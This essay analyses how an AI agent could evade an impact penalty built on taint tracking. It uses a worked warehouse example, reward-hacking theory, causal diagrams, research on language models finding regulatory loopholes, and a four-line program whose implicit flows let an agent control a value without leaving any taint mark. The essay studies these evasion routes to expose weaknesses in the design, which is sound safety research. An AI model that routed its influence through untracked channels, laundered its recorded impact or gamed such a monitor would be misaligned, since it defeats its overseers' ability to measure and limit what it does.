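# How an AI agent can evade an impact penalty based on taint tracking

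## What a taint-based impact penalty is

A taint-based impact penalty is a proposed way to discourage an AI agent from changing more of the world than its task requires. The designer marks every piece of state that the agent's actions touch, and the mark travels with data as it moves. Computer-security researchers call this mark taint. The agent loses reward in proportion to how much of the world ends up tainted. The proposal combines two lines of work that developed separately. Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Taint tracking comes from computer security, where it helps keep secrets and hostile input under control.

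Penalizing an agent for taint gives it an incentive its designer does not want, which is to produce the same effects while leaving less taint. Taint laundering means producing an effect by a route that leaves less taint than complete tracking would record, whether or not the agent intends this.

### Why designers penalise impact

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part describes what the agent should achieve, which the designer has usually thought about. The environment part describes how the agent should treat everything else, so the designer has to anticipate anything that could go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes won't learn to avoid a vase in its path unless the designer accounts for the vase in the reward.

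An impact penalty is a crude substitute for the missing environment part. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are suspect by default. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives a more ambitious reason. A catastrophe is a very large change, so an agent that avoids large changes might also avoid catastrophes, without first being taught the full range of human values. The paper cites a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. Low-impact research addresses the requirement that the AI do nothing else.

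Lindner and colleagues write the general form of most such proposals as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is a comparison state, usually the world as it would be if the agent did nothing, and $d$ measures how far the actual state is from that baseline. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of measured impact.

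*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that the designer can choose the baseline and the distance measure separately, and both choices cause problems. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the agent is also penalized for changes caused by other people or the weather. An inaction baseline, the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, avoids this, but someone has to estimate what that world would be like. Naiff and Goel add that almost any action, even lifting a finger, eventually alters the weather and much else through it. An impact measure therefore has to count only effects that the agent could predict.

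A taint-based penalty records what the agent touched, then what those things touched, and adds up the result. This looks attractive because it requires only a record of what happened in the real world, instead of an estimate of what would have happened in an unrealised one.

### How taint tracking works

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* formalized this bookkeeping. In her model, processes move information between storage objects such as files and program variables. Each object belongs to a security class, and a flow relation determines whether information may flow from one class to another. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the result of a computation the lowest class that is at or above the classes of all its inputs. The classes form a finite lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have both a lowest upper bound of this kind and a greatest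 lower bound. If the only classes are public and secret, for example, the sum of a public number and a secret number is secret.

Some objects have a fixed class, so the system must forbid any flow of higher-class information into them. Other objects have a class that changes with their contents, and the system raises it when higher-class information arrives. Taint tracking works the second way.

Denning defined flow broadly, as one piece of information affecting the value of another. The paper then considers only operations that transfer information between objects, such as copying, assignment and message sending. It excludes covert channels, such as a process signaling by changing the load on the system. From the start, then, work on information flow has left out some of the ways one piece of information can affect another, and a penalty based on taint has the same gap.

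In software security, the mark is often a single bit. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) describes the technique as tracking information between sources, where taint enters, and sinks, where the system looks for it. A taint policy must specify how new taint arises, how it spreads as instructions execute, and what the system checks. The propagation rule, which governs how taint spreads, is usually a logical "or", so a result is tainted if any operand is.

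Their example is a three-line program. The first line reads a number from the user and doubles it, the second adds 5, and the third jumps to the memory address given by the result. User input is a source, so if the user types 20, the first line produces a tainted 40. The second line produces a tainted 45, because one of its operands was tainted. The third line is a sink. The policy forbids jumps to tainted addresses because attackers use such jumps to hijack programs, so the machine halts.

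Schwartz and colleagues also name two kinds of error in taint tracking. Overtainting marks a value that does not derive from a source, which causes false alarms in attack detection. Under an impact penalty, it penalizes the agent for things it did not do. Undertainting misses a flow that does come from a source, so an attack can go undetected, or an impact penalty can leave some of the agent's influence unpenalized.

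### The penalty formula

To turn taint into a penalty, let the agent's actions be the source and let the reward calculation be the sink. The agent then chooses its policy $\pi$, its rule for acting, to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\,R \;-\; \lambda \sum_i w_i\,\tau_i\Big]$$

$R$ is the task reward over an episode. The sum runs over the variables that describe the world, $\tau_i$ is 1 if variable $i$ is tainted when the episode ends and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ lets the designer penalize taint on a bank balance more than taint on a scratch file. The designer could instead apply the penalty at every time step, or let $\tau_i$ take values between 0 and 1. A single penalty at the end is the simplest version, and it is enough to show the incentive.

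The propagation rule decides what $\tau_i$ will be. In the logical-or form,

$$\tau_j(t+1) = a_j(t) \;\lor \bigvee_{i \in \text{In}_j(t)} \tau_i(t)$$

where $a_j(t)$ is 1 if the agent writes to variable $j$ at time $t$, and $\text{In}_j(t)$ is the set of variables that the tracker has recorded as inputs to $j$ at that step. A variable that nobody updates counts as its own input and so keeps its mark. One that somebody overwrites with clean data loses it.

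The penalty depends largely on $\text{In}_j(t)$, which lists the recorded inputs to $j$ and may omit some of what actually determined $j$. An untracked channel is a causal route from the agent to the world along which the propagation rule passes no taint.

The formula also changes what happens at a sink. In the three-line program, a tainted value at a sink stops the machine. Under the penalty, the machine keeps running, and the agent can weigh the penalty for taint against reward. Its optimisation then searches for ways to earn that reward with a smaller penalty.

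### Marks for secrets and marks for influence

Most of the theory concerns confidentiality labels, which mark secrets, but an impact penalty uses an integrity label, which marks untrusted influence. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) gives everyday examples of both. A phone system protects confidentiality when it labels the user's location and raises an alarm if an app sends it to a third party. A web server protects integrity when it labels user input and keeps it out of system files. The two are formally dual, because the same definitions work for both once "secret" is replaced with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". Results about leaking secrets are therefore relevant to an agent that hides its influence.

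*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) has a small calculation that shows the difference between tracking readers and tracking writers. Suppose users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text that combines them, because its label keeps only the readers on both lists. Now suppose the same lists record who could have written each document. Any of the four users could have contributed to the combined text, so its label includes everyone on either list. Taint in an impact penalty is a list of possible writers, and all that matters is whether the agent is on it.

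The reversal makes the designer's task harder. Lecture notes from Purdue University's *CS590U Access Control* observe that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but can introduce low-integrity information without reading anything. A designer can therefore protect secrets by restricting what a program reads. An impact penalty has no equivalent defence, because the agent is itself the source of the taint and every action it takes creates more. The designer has to rely on tracking the taint outward, through software they may not control and people they certainly do not. Officially removing the taint is called declassification for secrets and endorsement for influence.

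### A warehouse example

For example, an agent manages a warehouse and receives a reward of 10 if somebody orders extra stock. It can place the order itself through the purchasing system, which changes and taints four variables: the order record, the supplier's account, the delivery schedule and the shelf. Or it can leave a note for a clerk, who reads it and places the same order. This takes longer, and the delay reduces the reward by 1. The tracker taints the note, but it has no rule for tracking influence through the clerk's thinking, so taint doesn't spread to the order the clerk places. Every variable has weight 1.

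| | Agent places the order | Agent leaves a note |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward after delay | 10 | 9 |
| Variables that differ from a world where the agent does nothing | 4 | 5 (the same four and the note) |
| Variables that carry taint | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty | 4λ | λ |

The supplier ships the same goods and the same shelf fills up. Using the note changes slightly more variables, since the note itself is a new object. But the penalty falls by three quarters, and when λ is high enough, that reduction outweighs the delay.

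All this depends on taint stopping at the clerk. If the tracker passed taint through people, the note would leave five marked variables and the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

### Two ideas of impact

The second and third rows of the table measure different things. The taint count is the number of variables reached by starting at the agent's action and repeatedly moving from each variable to the ones computed from it. The other row is the number of differences between two worlds, one with the agent's action and one without.

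The note makes a difference without leaving a traced path. An action can also leave a traced path while making almost no difference. Suppose the clerk was about to order the same stock, and the agent orders it a minute earlier. A tracker marks all four variables because the agent's action produced them. But the outcome is nearly the same as if the agent had done nothing, because the clerk would have filled the same shelf. Both measures are reasonable. A court would need the traced path to establish who signed the order, while a planner would need the difference to see what the agent changed.

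Impact penalties are mainly meant to limit how much an agent changes its environment. A taint-based penalty uses taint marks as a proxy for that change, and the proxy is good only where the tracked paths match the real causes.

Security research has a strict version of the difference idea, called noninterference, which computer scientists at the research institute SRI developed. One party does not interfere with another if the second party's outputs would be the same whatever the first party did. The formal definition that Schoepe and colleagues use for secrets compares two runs of a program that start with the same public data but possibly different secrets. The program satisfies noninterference if the public outputs of any two such runs match.

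In the warehouse, noninterference with the shelf means that the shelf would look the same whatever the agent did. An agent meant to get the shelf restocked cannot meet that standard and do its job. Impact penalties relax the standard by comparing the agent's behaviour with only one alternative, usually doing nothing, and by penalising any difference according to its size instead of forbidding it.

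A taint tracker monitors a single run, and inspecting that run alone can't reveal what would have happened in another. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system. They show that its taint tracking can enforce a property covering direct flows of data, which is weaker than noninterference for their purposes because it ignores what an observer learns from the agent's choice of actions. They decided against enforcing noninterference, which would essentially mean banning any tool that may write public data once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets. That is a reasonable choice for a security product, which aims to stop most practical attacks. It is less suitable for a penalty, because the agent can use any influence outside the guarantee without being penalized.

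### Taint tracking on language-model agents

By 2026 taint tracking had become a defence for language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent reads and follows them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the defences as tracking where information comes from, how it spreads, and whether it may influence sensitive actions.

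Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a planner of this kind called FIDES. It attaches a confidentiality label and an integrity label to each message and tool result. The language model's output receives the combined label of everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell exactly which inputs shaped an answer. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a policy. If an untrusted email helped produce a request to send company data to an outside address, the system blocks the call. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt-injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for such agents.

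Other systems vary the design. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several, including CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter to track dependencies between values, and SPIDES, which carries labels from parts of a web page to the agent's clicks and typing. *SafeFlow* (2026) extends tracking to groups of agents. When its developers switched off taint propagation but kept the later checks, attacks succeeded more often on every benchmark than when they removed any other component. The later checks could no longer connect a series of innocent-looking steps into one harmful chain. This is good evidence that propagated marks carry information that checks on individual actions lack.

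All these systems use taint at run time, when a monitor blocks an action or refers it to a human. None uses it to train the model. They also usually label outside data to protect the agent, as FIDES does, treating the planning model as trusted. An impact penalty instead labels the agent's own actions, because it is meant to protect the world from the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is closer to this approach, since it treats the model itself as an untrusted component that may attack its own controls. But it also proposes enforcement rather than a penalty on reward, and it warns that combined labels soon spread to everything, a problem called label creep. *APPA* (2026), a run-time monitor that also treats the model as untrusted, leaves covert timing channels outside its formal scope, much as Denning left covert channels outside hers fifty years earlier.

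### Has anyone trained an agent this way?

No published work appears to have trained an agent under a taint-based impact penalty. Three neighbours each share part of the design.

The first is Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built on top of FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They told the model which labels its data carried and which policies governed each tool. They also gave it examples showing that opening an untrusted document would taint its context and restrict what it could do next. Before opening one, the agent had to explain why it needed to and list the calls it meant to make afterwards. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human intervention, and it cut the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. So a current model can plan around taint once it is told the rules, even without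 training. Prudentia generally keeps its context clean by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, which is what the designers wanted, so this is not laundering.

Among systems trained with a reward, the closest to a taint-based impact penalty is an agent for command-line work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward that gives weight 0.60 to one of its two task terms and subtracts, among other things, 0.20 times a measure of excess authority, 0.75 times the severity of blocked actions and 0.12 for forbidden reads. Its developers meant these terms to change which behaviour is best, so that the agent would prefer routes needing fewer permissions. The reward resembles $R - \lambda \sum_i w_i \tau_i$, but it penalizes permissions and attempts, and it doesn't use taint marks to track the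 consequences of an action after it is carried out.

Impact penalties that use a baseline but no taint have been used in training for longer. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a simple penalty at several values of λ by training agents on grid-world tasks designed for studying side effects. The penalty almost always reduced the agents' performance on the task, and no single value of λ was clearly best.

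We therefore have to use the formula, theorems about information flow, and the behaviour of systems like these to predict what an agent would do under the taint version.

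## Why an agent would avoid taint without reducing its influence

The penalty charges an agent for the taint that the tracker records. If the record misses some of the agent's influence, the agent can lower the charge by changing less of the world, or by moving its influence to places the tracker doesn't follow. The prediction that an agent will sometimes move its influence rests on four premises:

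1. The agent optimises task reward minus λ times recorded taint, or training shapes it as if it did.
2. On at least one route to the task, recorded taint falls short of the agent's real influence.
3. That route costs less in lost reward than it saves in penalty.
4. The agent can find the route.

This argument doesn't require the agent to resent its designer or want to deceive anyone. The cost premise follows from arithmetic, and whether the other premises hold depends on how well the tracker works and how trained models behave.

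### The break-even point

Suppose an agent can finish a task directly, for task reward $R_D$ and recorded taint $T_D$, or by a laundered route, for reward $R_L$ and recorded taint $T_L$. Laundering gives the higher score when

$$R_L - \lambda T_L > R_D - \lambda T_D, \quad\text{or}\quad R_D - R_L < \lambda\,(T_D - T_L)$$

The left side of the rearranged inequality is what the agent loses by laundering, and the right side is the penalty it avoids. Neither side includes the agent's real influence on the world.

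In the warehouse, the agent can place an order itself, which scores 10 − 4λ, or leave a note for a clerk, which scores 9 − λ. Doing nothing scores 0. The note brings 1 point less reward but adds 3 fewer units of taint, so it beats the direct order once λ passes 1/3, and it beats doing nothing until λ reaches 9. A complete tracker would mark all five variables that the note changes, so the note would score 9 − 5λ, which is always worse than the direct order. The agent would then order directly until λ reached 2.5, and do nothing above that.

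| Penalty weight λ | Choice when taint stops at the clerk | Recorded taint | Variables that really change | Choice under complete tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Orders directly | 4 | 4 | Orders directly |
| 1/3 to 2.5 | Leaves a note | 1 | 5 | Orders directly |
| 2.5 to 9 | Leaves a note | 1 | 5 | Does nothing |
| Above 9 | Does nothing | 0 | 0 | Does nothing |

Raising the penalty weight from 1/3 to 9 makes the penalty 27 times heavier without reducing the agent's effect on the warehouse. Once the weight passes 1/3, the outcome is slightly worse, because the agent changes an extra variable and the stock arrives late. A designer who watches only recorded taint sees it fall by three quarters and may well conclude that the penalty is working. At weights from 2.5 to 9, the agent still places an order that the designer meant to deter.

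Whether such a range exists depends on a simple ratio. If laundering costs something, it pays at some value of λ exactly when

$$\frac{R_L}{T_L} > \frac{R_D}{T_D}$$

which means that the laundered route earns more task reward per unit of recorded taint. The note earns 9 per unit and the direct order earns 2.5. The clerk would have to be very slow to close that gap, because the delay would have to cost at least 7.5 of the 10 points. And if a route leaves no recorded taint at all, no penalty weight can stop the agent from using it.

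However, an imperfect tracker can still remove the incentive. Suppose it follows the order through the clerk with probability $p$, perhaps by matching the text of the note to what the clerk types. The expected taint of the note is then 1 + 4$p$. At $p$ = 0.5 the expected taint is 3, and the agent uses the clerk only for λ between 1 and 3. At $p$ = 0.65 it is 3.6, both routes earn 2.5 per unit of taint, and the range disappears. So small gaps in the record do no harm in this example. But the tracker must track reliably on every route open to the agent, because the agent can choose any route where tracking is poor.

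The flat stretch in the table also arises because the example has only one job and one easy leak. If an agent had a hundred jobs and only some involved a clerk, it would give up many of the others as λ rose. Its total influence would fall, and unrecorded influence would make up a growing share of the remainder.

### When an imperfect measure is safe to optimise

A taint penalty is a proxy for a penalty on real influence. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when it is safe to optimise a proxy in place of the true reward. It defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. The warehouse is an example when λ = 1 and the true reward penalises every variable that really changes. Switching from the direct order to the note then raises the proxy reward from 6 to 8 but lowers the true reward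 from 6 to 4.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" considers the set of all stationary policies, which are rules that choose an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. It shows that two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if they rank every policy in the same order, leaving aside trivial rewards that rate all policies equally. A taint penalty with an untracked channel will usually rank some policies differently from a penalty on real influence, which makes it hackable.

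This condition is hard to meet if the agent can choose between actions at random. At λ = 0.2, the proxy and the true reward rank the warehouse agent's three options in the same order, with ordering directly first, leaving a note second and doing nothing last. But an agent that always leaves a note scores 8.8 on the proxy and 8.0 on the true reward, while one that orders directly 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 8.28 on both. Switching from this mixed policy to always leaving a note therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, even though an agent that fully optimised the proxy at this penalty weight would not use the clerk.

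Hackability means that some harmful change of policy would look like an improvement, but training may not lead to it. At λ = 0.2, for example, ordering directly is still the best policy on either measure. The result also requires a large set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a corrected companion theorem, which says that for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always some non-trivial proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and is still unhackable. A designer who restricted the agent to a few policies could therefore have an imperfect but unhackable measure, though the theorem gives no reason to think that a taint count would be one.

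The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related conclusion about employees in 1991. They showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong pay for those tasks draws effort away from the rest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI reward design, where an instruction to fetch coffee contains a second, unstated task of not harming anyone in the break room. One remedy from the economics is to weaken the incentive on the measurable task, which in the warehouse means keeping λ below 1/3. The agent then has no reason to use the clerk, but it also makes the same order it would have made with no penalty. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which builds on the same economics, adds that performance measures for AI are unusually transparent. An employee has to guess what the manager notices, but an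 agent that can read the propagation rule's code, or test the rule often enough, can learn exactly where taint stops.

### The incentive in a causal diagram

Designers can look for this kind of incentive before they settle any numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has special nodes for the agent's decision and for utility, the quantity the agent maximises. Here are two versions of the taint penalty in that form:

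```
Complete tracking       D ---> W ---> R
                               |
                               v
                               T ---> P

Incomplete tracking     D ---> W ---> R
                        |      |
                        |      v
                        +----> T ---> P
```

D is the agent's choice of route, W is what then happens in the world, T is the recorded taint, R is the task reward, and P = −λT is the penalty. The agent's total utility is R + P. In the complete version, T depends only on W, so the agent can lower its taint only by changing what happens. The incomplete version adds an arrow from D to T, so two routes can lead to nearly the same world but produce different amounts of recorded taint.

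Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X. Informally, the agent has one if its influence on X makes a difference to its utility. Formally, there must be an alternative decision $d$ such that, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_D\,]$$

Here $pa_D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if X took the value that $d$ would have given it, while the agent's actual decision still affected everything else as usual.

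At λ = 1, the agent's best policy in the warehouse is to leave a note, which scores 8. If only the recorded taint changed to 4, its value under a direct order, the agent would score 9 − 4 = 5, so it has a control incentive on taint. If instead only the order record changed to what it would be had the agent done nothing, the agent would not get the 9 points but would still lose 1 for the note. Its score would be −1, so it also has a control incentive on the order. Together, these incentives give the agent reason to get the order placed while keeping its recorded part in it small.

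Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. Both diagrams above meet this condition for taint, as any working penalty must, because a penalty can guide the agent only if the agent can affect its size. The warning sign in the lower diagram is the path from D to T that bypasses W.

One example is a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and so has an incentive to change its users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to win. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the incentive disappears. The designer of a taint penalty can't use the same fix, because cutting the link between measured taint (T) and utility would remove the penalty.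 The designer would instead have to cut the direct arrow from the agent's decision (D) to T, which requires a complete taint tracker.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph of this kind doesn't show how strong an incentive is. At λ = 0.2 the graph is the same and the agent still has a control incentive on taint, but it orders directly because the saving is too small. The break-even condition shows whether the saving is large enough. The designer also has to know the causal structure in advance, and an untracked channel is often one that nobody thought to include in the graph.

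### Intention and selection

An agent may launder taint because it is trying to keep its taint low, or because training strengthened a habit that happens to leave little taint. The break-even condition covers both cases, but the two kinds of agent behave differently when circumstances change.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can tell the cases apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. He intends to get the payout, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn the garage if the car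 were certain to burn anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive: a path from the decision, through the outcome, to utility.

The definition suggests an experiment in which the designer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. In the warehouse, the designer could fix recorded taint at 1 whichever route the agent takes. A direct order then scores 10 − λ and a note scores 9 − λ. An agent that was using the clerk to keep taint low goes back to ordering directly, while an agent with a trained habit of leaving notes keeps leaving them.

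Researchers have seen this kind of habit in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not by itself the agent's reason for running right. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

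The test can mislead when the intervention itself gives the agent information. Ward and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added remark probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Similarly, a capable agent that learned of a change to the tracker might behave differently because it suspected an inspection.

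An agent that has no idea of taint could still develop a habit of laundering. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how training strengthens whatever internal patterns produce high-scoring behaviour, whether or not those patterns aim at the score. Suppose that early in training the warehouse agent sometimes orders directly and sometimes leaves notes. At λ = 1 the notes score 8 and the direct orders 6, so training strengthens whatever made the agent write notes, which could be a simple rule such as "when stock runs low, tell the clerk". The first premise therefore holds for the training process even if nothing inside the agent computes a penalty.

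If the designer closes the clerk route, an agent that intends low taint may look for another leak straight away, while an agent that uses clerks out of habit needs further training before it finds one. But the habit may persist where nobody measures taint, in which case the agent will keep sending its orders through clerks even though this benefits no one.

Taint laundering, whether intended or not, is different from *agency laundering*, which is Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for a way of avoiding blame in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. In their example, a head of department wants to abolish a subject and hands the decision to a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, she points to the committee. This fits their definition because she is morally responsible for the outcome, gives someone else a causal part in it, and presents that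 part as neutral or reliable, which hides the extent of her own part, so that she fails to account for what she did. She would not have laundered her agency if she had set up the same committee out of a real commitment to democratic government, even if its vote was just as predictable.

The committee and the clerk play similar causal roles, but the wrong that Rubel and colleagues describe is preventing other people from demanding an explanation. Taint laundering can happen without anyone being responsible or misled. The warehouse agent could sign its note and explain in full why it wants the stock. Everyone would then know that the agent was behind the order, and the recorded taint would still be 1.

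### Whether a model would find the route

Even if the arithmetic is right, a real model might not find the clerk. Incentive analysis assumes an agent that is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, as *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) puts it.

The best evidence on this point comes from SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 32 of them from real regulations with known loopholes, on subjects such as drug patents and insider trading, and removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes. They planted loopholes in the other 40, half of which are set in realistic institutions and half in invented worlds.

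They then trained the open language model Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning in each setting. Qwen read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model identified the actions in the plan, simulated the results and scored them. Nobody asked Qwen to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting one, the system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke that rule received no reward. On the historical settings, Qwen rediscovered an average of 61.25% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Four other open models found between 46% and 52%.

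One of the plans comes close to laundering because it achieves the rewarded outcome while leaving less of a record. The setting rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply, and the airline can confiscate miles or suspend the frequent-flyer account of anyone who breaks its ticket terms. The model proposed hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere further on and gets off at the connection. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags travel to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. Liu and colleagues read the advice about accounts as aimed at the airline's system for detecting skipped flights.

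Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalties by multiplying only the losses in each scoring scheme, not the gains, by a coefficient, also called λ. In the social-media setting, for instance, the original losses are 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. They tried values of λ from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed roughly the same. At 20 times the original penalties, the model still recovered most of the historical loopholes.

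This resembles the flat stretch in the warehouse table and may have the same cause, since a heavier penalty has little effect on a plan that never triggers it. The sweep shows only that heavier penalties did not deter the model from finding loopholes. It is no evidence that penalties encouraged the model to find them, because it found about as many with the penalties switched off.

SocioHack is weaker evidence about taint than its headline number suggests. It did not involve taint tracking, and it penalized bad outcomes such as a suspended account, whereas a taint penalty applies to a measure of influence. The system's growing list of prohibitions also kept pushing the model towards new strategies, which a fixed taint rule would not do. How much the training contributed is unclear. When Liu and colleagues sampled many plans from the untrained model, they recovered 53.75% of the historical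 loopholes, and on the invented worlds this method scored 60.6%, compared with 52.1% for training. The untrained model evidently had much of the skill already, and for the historical cases it may have come from reading about the loopholes. An agent facing a newly built impact tracker might have no such reading to draw on. Even so, the results strongly suggest that a model needs neither instructions nor unusual ability to find a gap between a rule and its purpose.

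*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence that a penalty can instead reduce the behavior it targets. The experiments took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cheat on a task and deducted a flat amount from its reward whenever the training system detected cheating. The cheating rate fell below 20%, larger deductions worked better than smaller ones, and the model still did the legitimate task. But the training system had access to the true reward or to whether the model had cheated, which is like having a complete taint tracker. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) found that when designers have to rely on a monitor that can be wrong, models can learn to evade it.

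An agent may also miss a high-reward strategy because it never tries it. *The behavioral selection model* notes that many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never explored them. In the warehouse, this matters most when λ is between 2.5 and 9. A direct order then loses points, so an agent that starts by ordering directly soon learns to do nothing and scores 0. The note would score higher, but training can't reinforce behavior the agent has never tried. A penalty that is heavy from the start might therefore suppress laundering for a while by suppressing all activity. If the designer instead raises λ gradually from a low value, the agent is still placing orders when the note becomes the better option, so it has more chances to discover it.

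An agent can also find a route by planning instead of trial and error. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia to plan around taint without extra training. On tasks that don't depend on what an untrusted document contains, it completed up to 25% more than FIDES without human help, largely because it avoided opening documents it didn't need. Prudentia wasn't laundering taint, but an agent that understood an impact tracker equally well could work out in advance that taint stops at the clerk and leave a note on its first day.

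## Influence that leaves no data trail

In the warehouse, taint stops at the clerk because the tracker has no rule for people. The tracker can also miss influence inside a short computer program, even when it records every instruction that runs. The agent's choice can determine which instructions run, and the tracker records nothing for the ones that don't.

Security researchers distinguish two ways one value can influence another. An explicit flow copies a value or computes with it, as in `b := a + 5`. In an implicit flow, one value affects another by determining which instructions run. Suppose b starts at 0 and the program runs `if a = 0 then b := 1`. The only value the program writes to b is the constant 1, so a tracker that follows copying and arithmetic leaves b unmarked, even though b now reveals whether a was 0.

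The natural fix, marking every variable that the program assigns under a tainted condition, still misses some influence. If a is tainted and determines whether the branch that assigns b runs, b gets a mark only when the branch runs, although its value depends on a just as much when it doesn't. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe et al., 2019) calls the flow observable when the branch runs and hidden when it doesn't.

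### A four-line example

Programmers can chain an observable and a hidden flow so that the final result never carries a mark:

```
y := 1
z := 1
if a = 0 then y := 0
if y = 1 then z := 0
```

The agent sets `a` to 0 or 1, so `a` is tainted. The tracker follows explicit flows and also taints anything assigned under a tainted condition.

| Step | Run with a = 0 | Run with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `y := 1`, `z := 1` | y = 1 and z = 1, both unmarked | y = 1 and z = 1, both unmarked |
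| `if a = 0 then y := 0` | Branch runs: y = 0, marked | Branch doesn't run: y = 1, unmarked |
| `if y = 1 then z := 0` | Branch doesn't run: z = 1, unmarked | Branch runs under an unmarked condition: z = 0, unmarked |

In both runs, z ends up equal to 1 − a and untainted, so the agent controls z completely without tainting it. The run with a = 0 does taint y, but y is a scratch variable that a designer might give little weight, and a later `y := 1` outside any branch would clear the taint.

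The same trick works against labels that track untrusted influence, which are the kind an impact penalty needs. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), Russo and Sabelfeld used a variant of this program to expose an error in a published scheme for tracking untrusted data. Under that scheme, an attacker's value could determine a variable that was still labeled "trusted" when the program ended.

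### Why one run is not enough

No propagation rule that works only from the instructions that run can fix this exactly. Two harmless variants of the program show why. Variant A leaves out `z := 0`, so z is always 1. Variant B leaves out `y := 0`, so z is always 0. The agent has no influence on z in either variant, so an exact tracker would never mark it.

With a = 0, the original program skips `z := 0`, so its run is identical to a run of variant A. With a = 1, it skips `y := 0`, so its run is identical to a run of variant B. A tracker that leaves z unmarked in both variants must also leave it unmarked in both runs of the original. If the tracker marks z in the original, it also marks z in a variant where the agent has no influence on z.

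Russo and Sabelfeld used this argument to prove that no run-time monitor can have all four of the following properties:

- It does not look ahead, meaning that instructions still to come do not affect its decisions.
- It does not look aside, meaning that instructions in a branch the program skips do not affect its decisions.
- It is sound, meaning that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs, except by making the program stop producing them.
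- It is permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a program that a standard static analysis certifies as safe. A static analysis examines the code before it runs.

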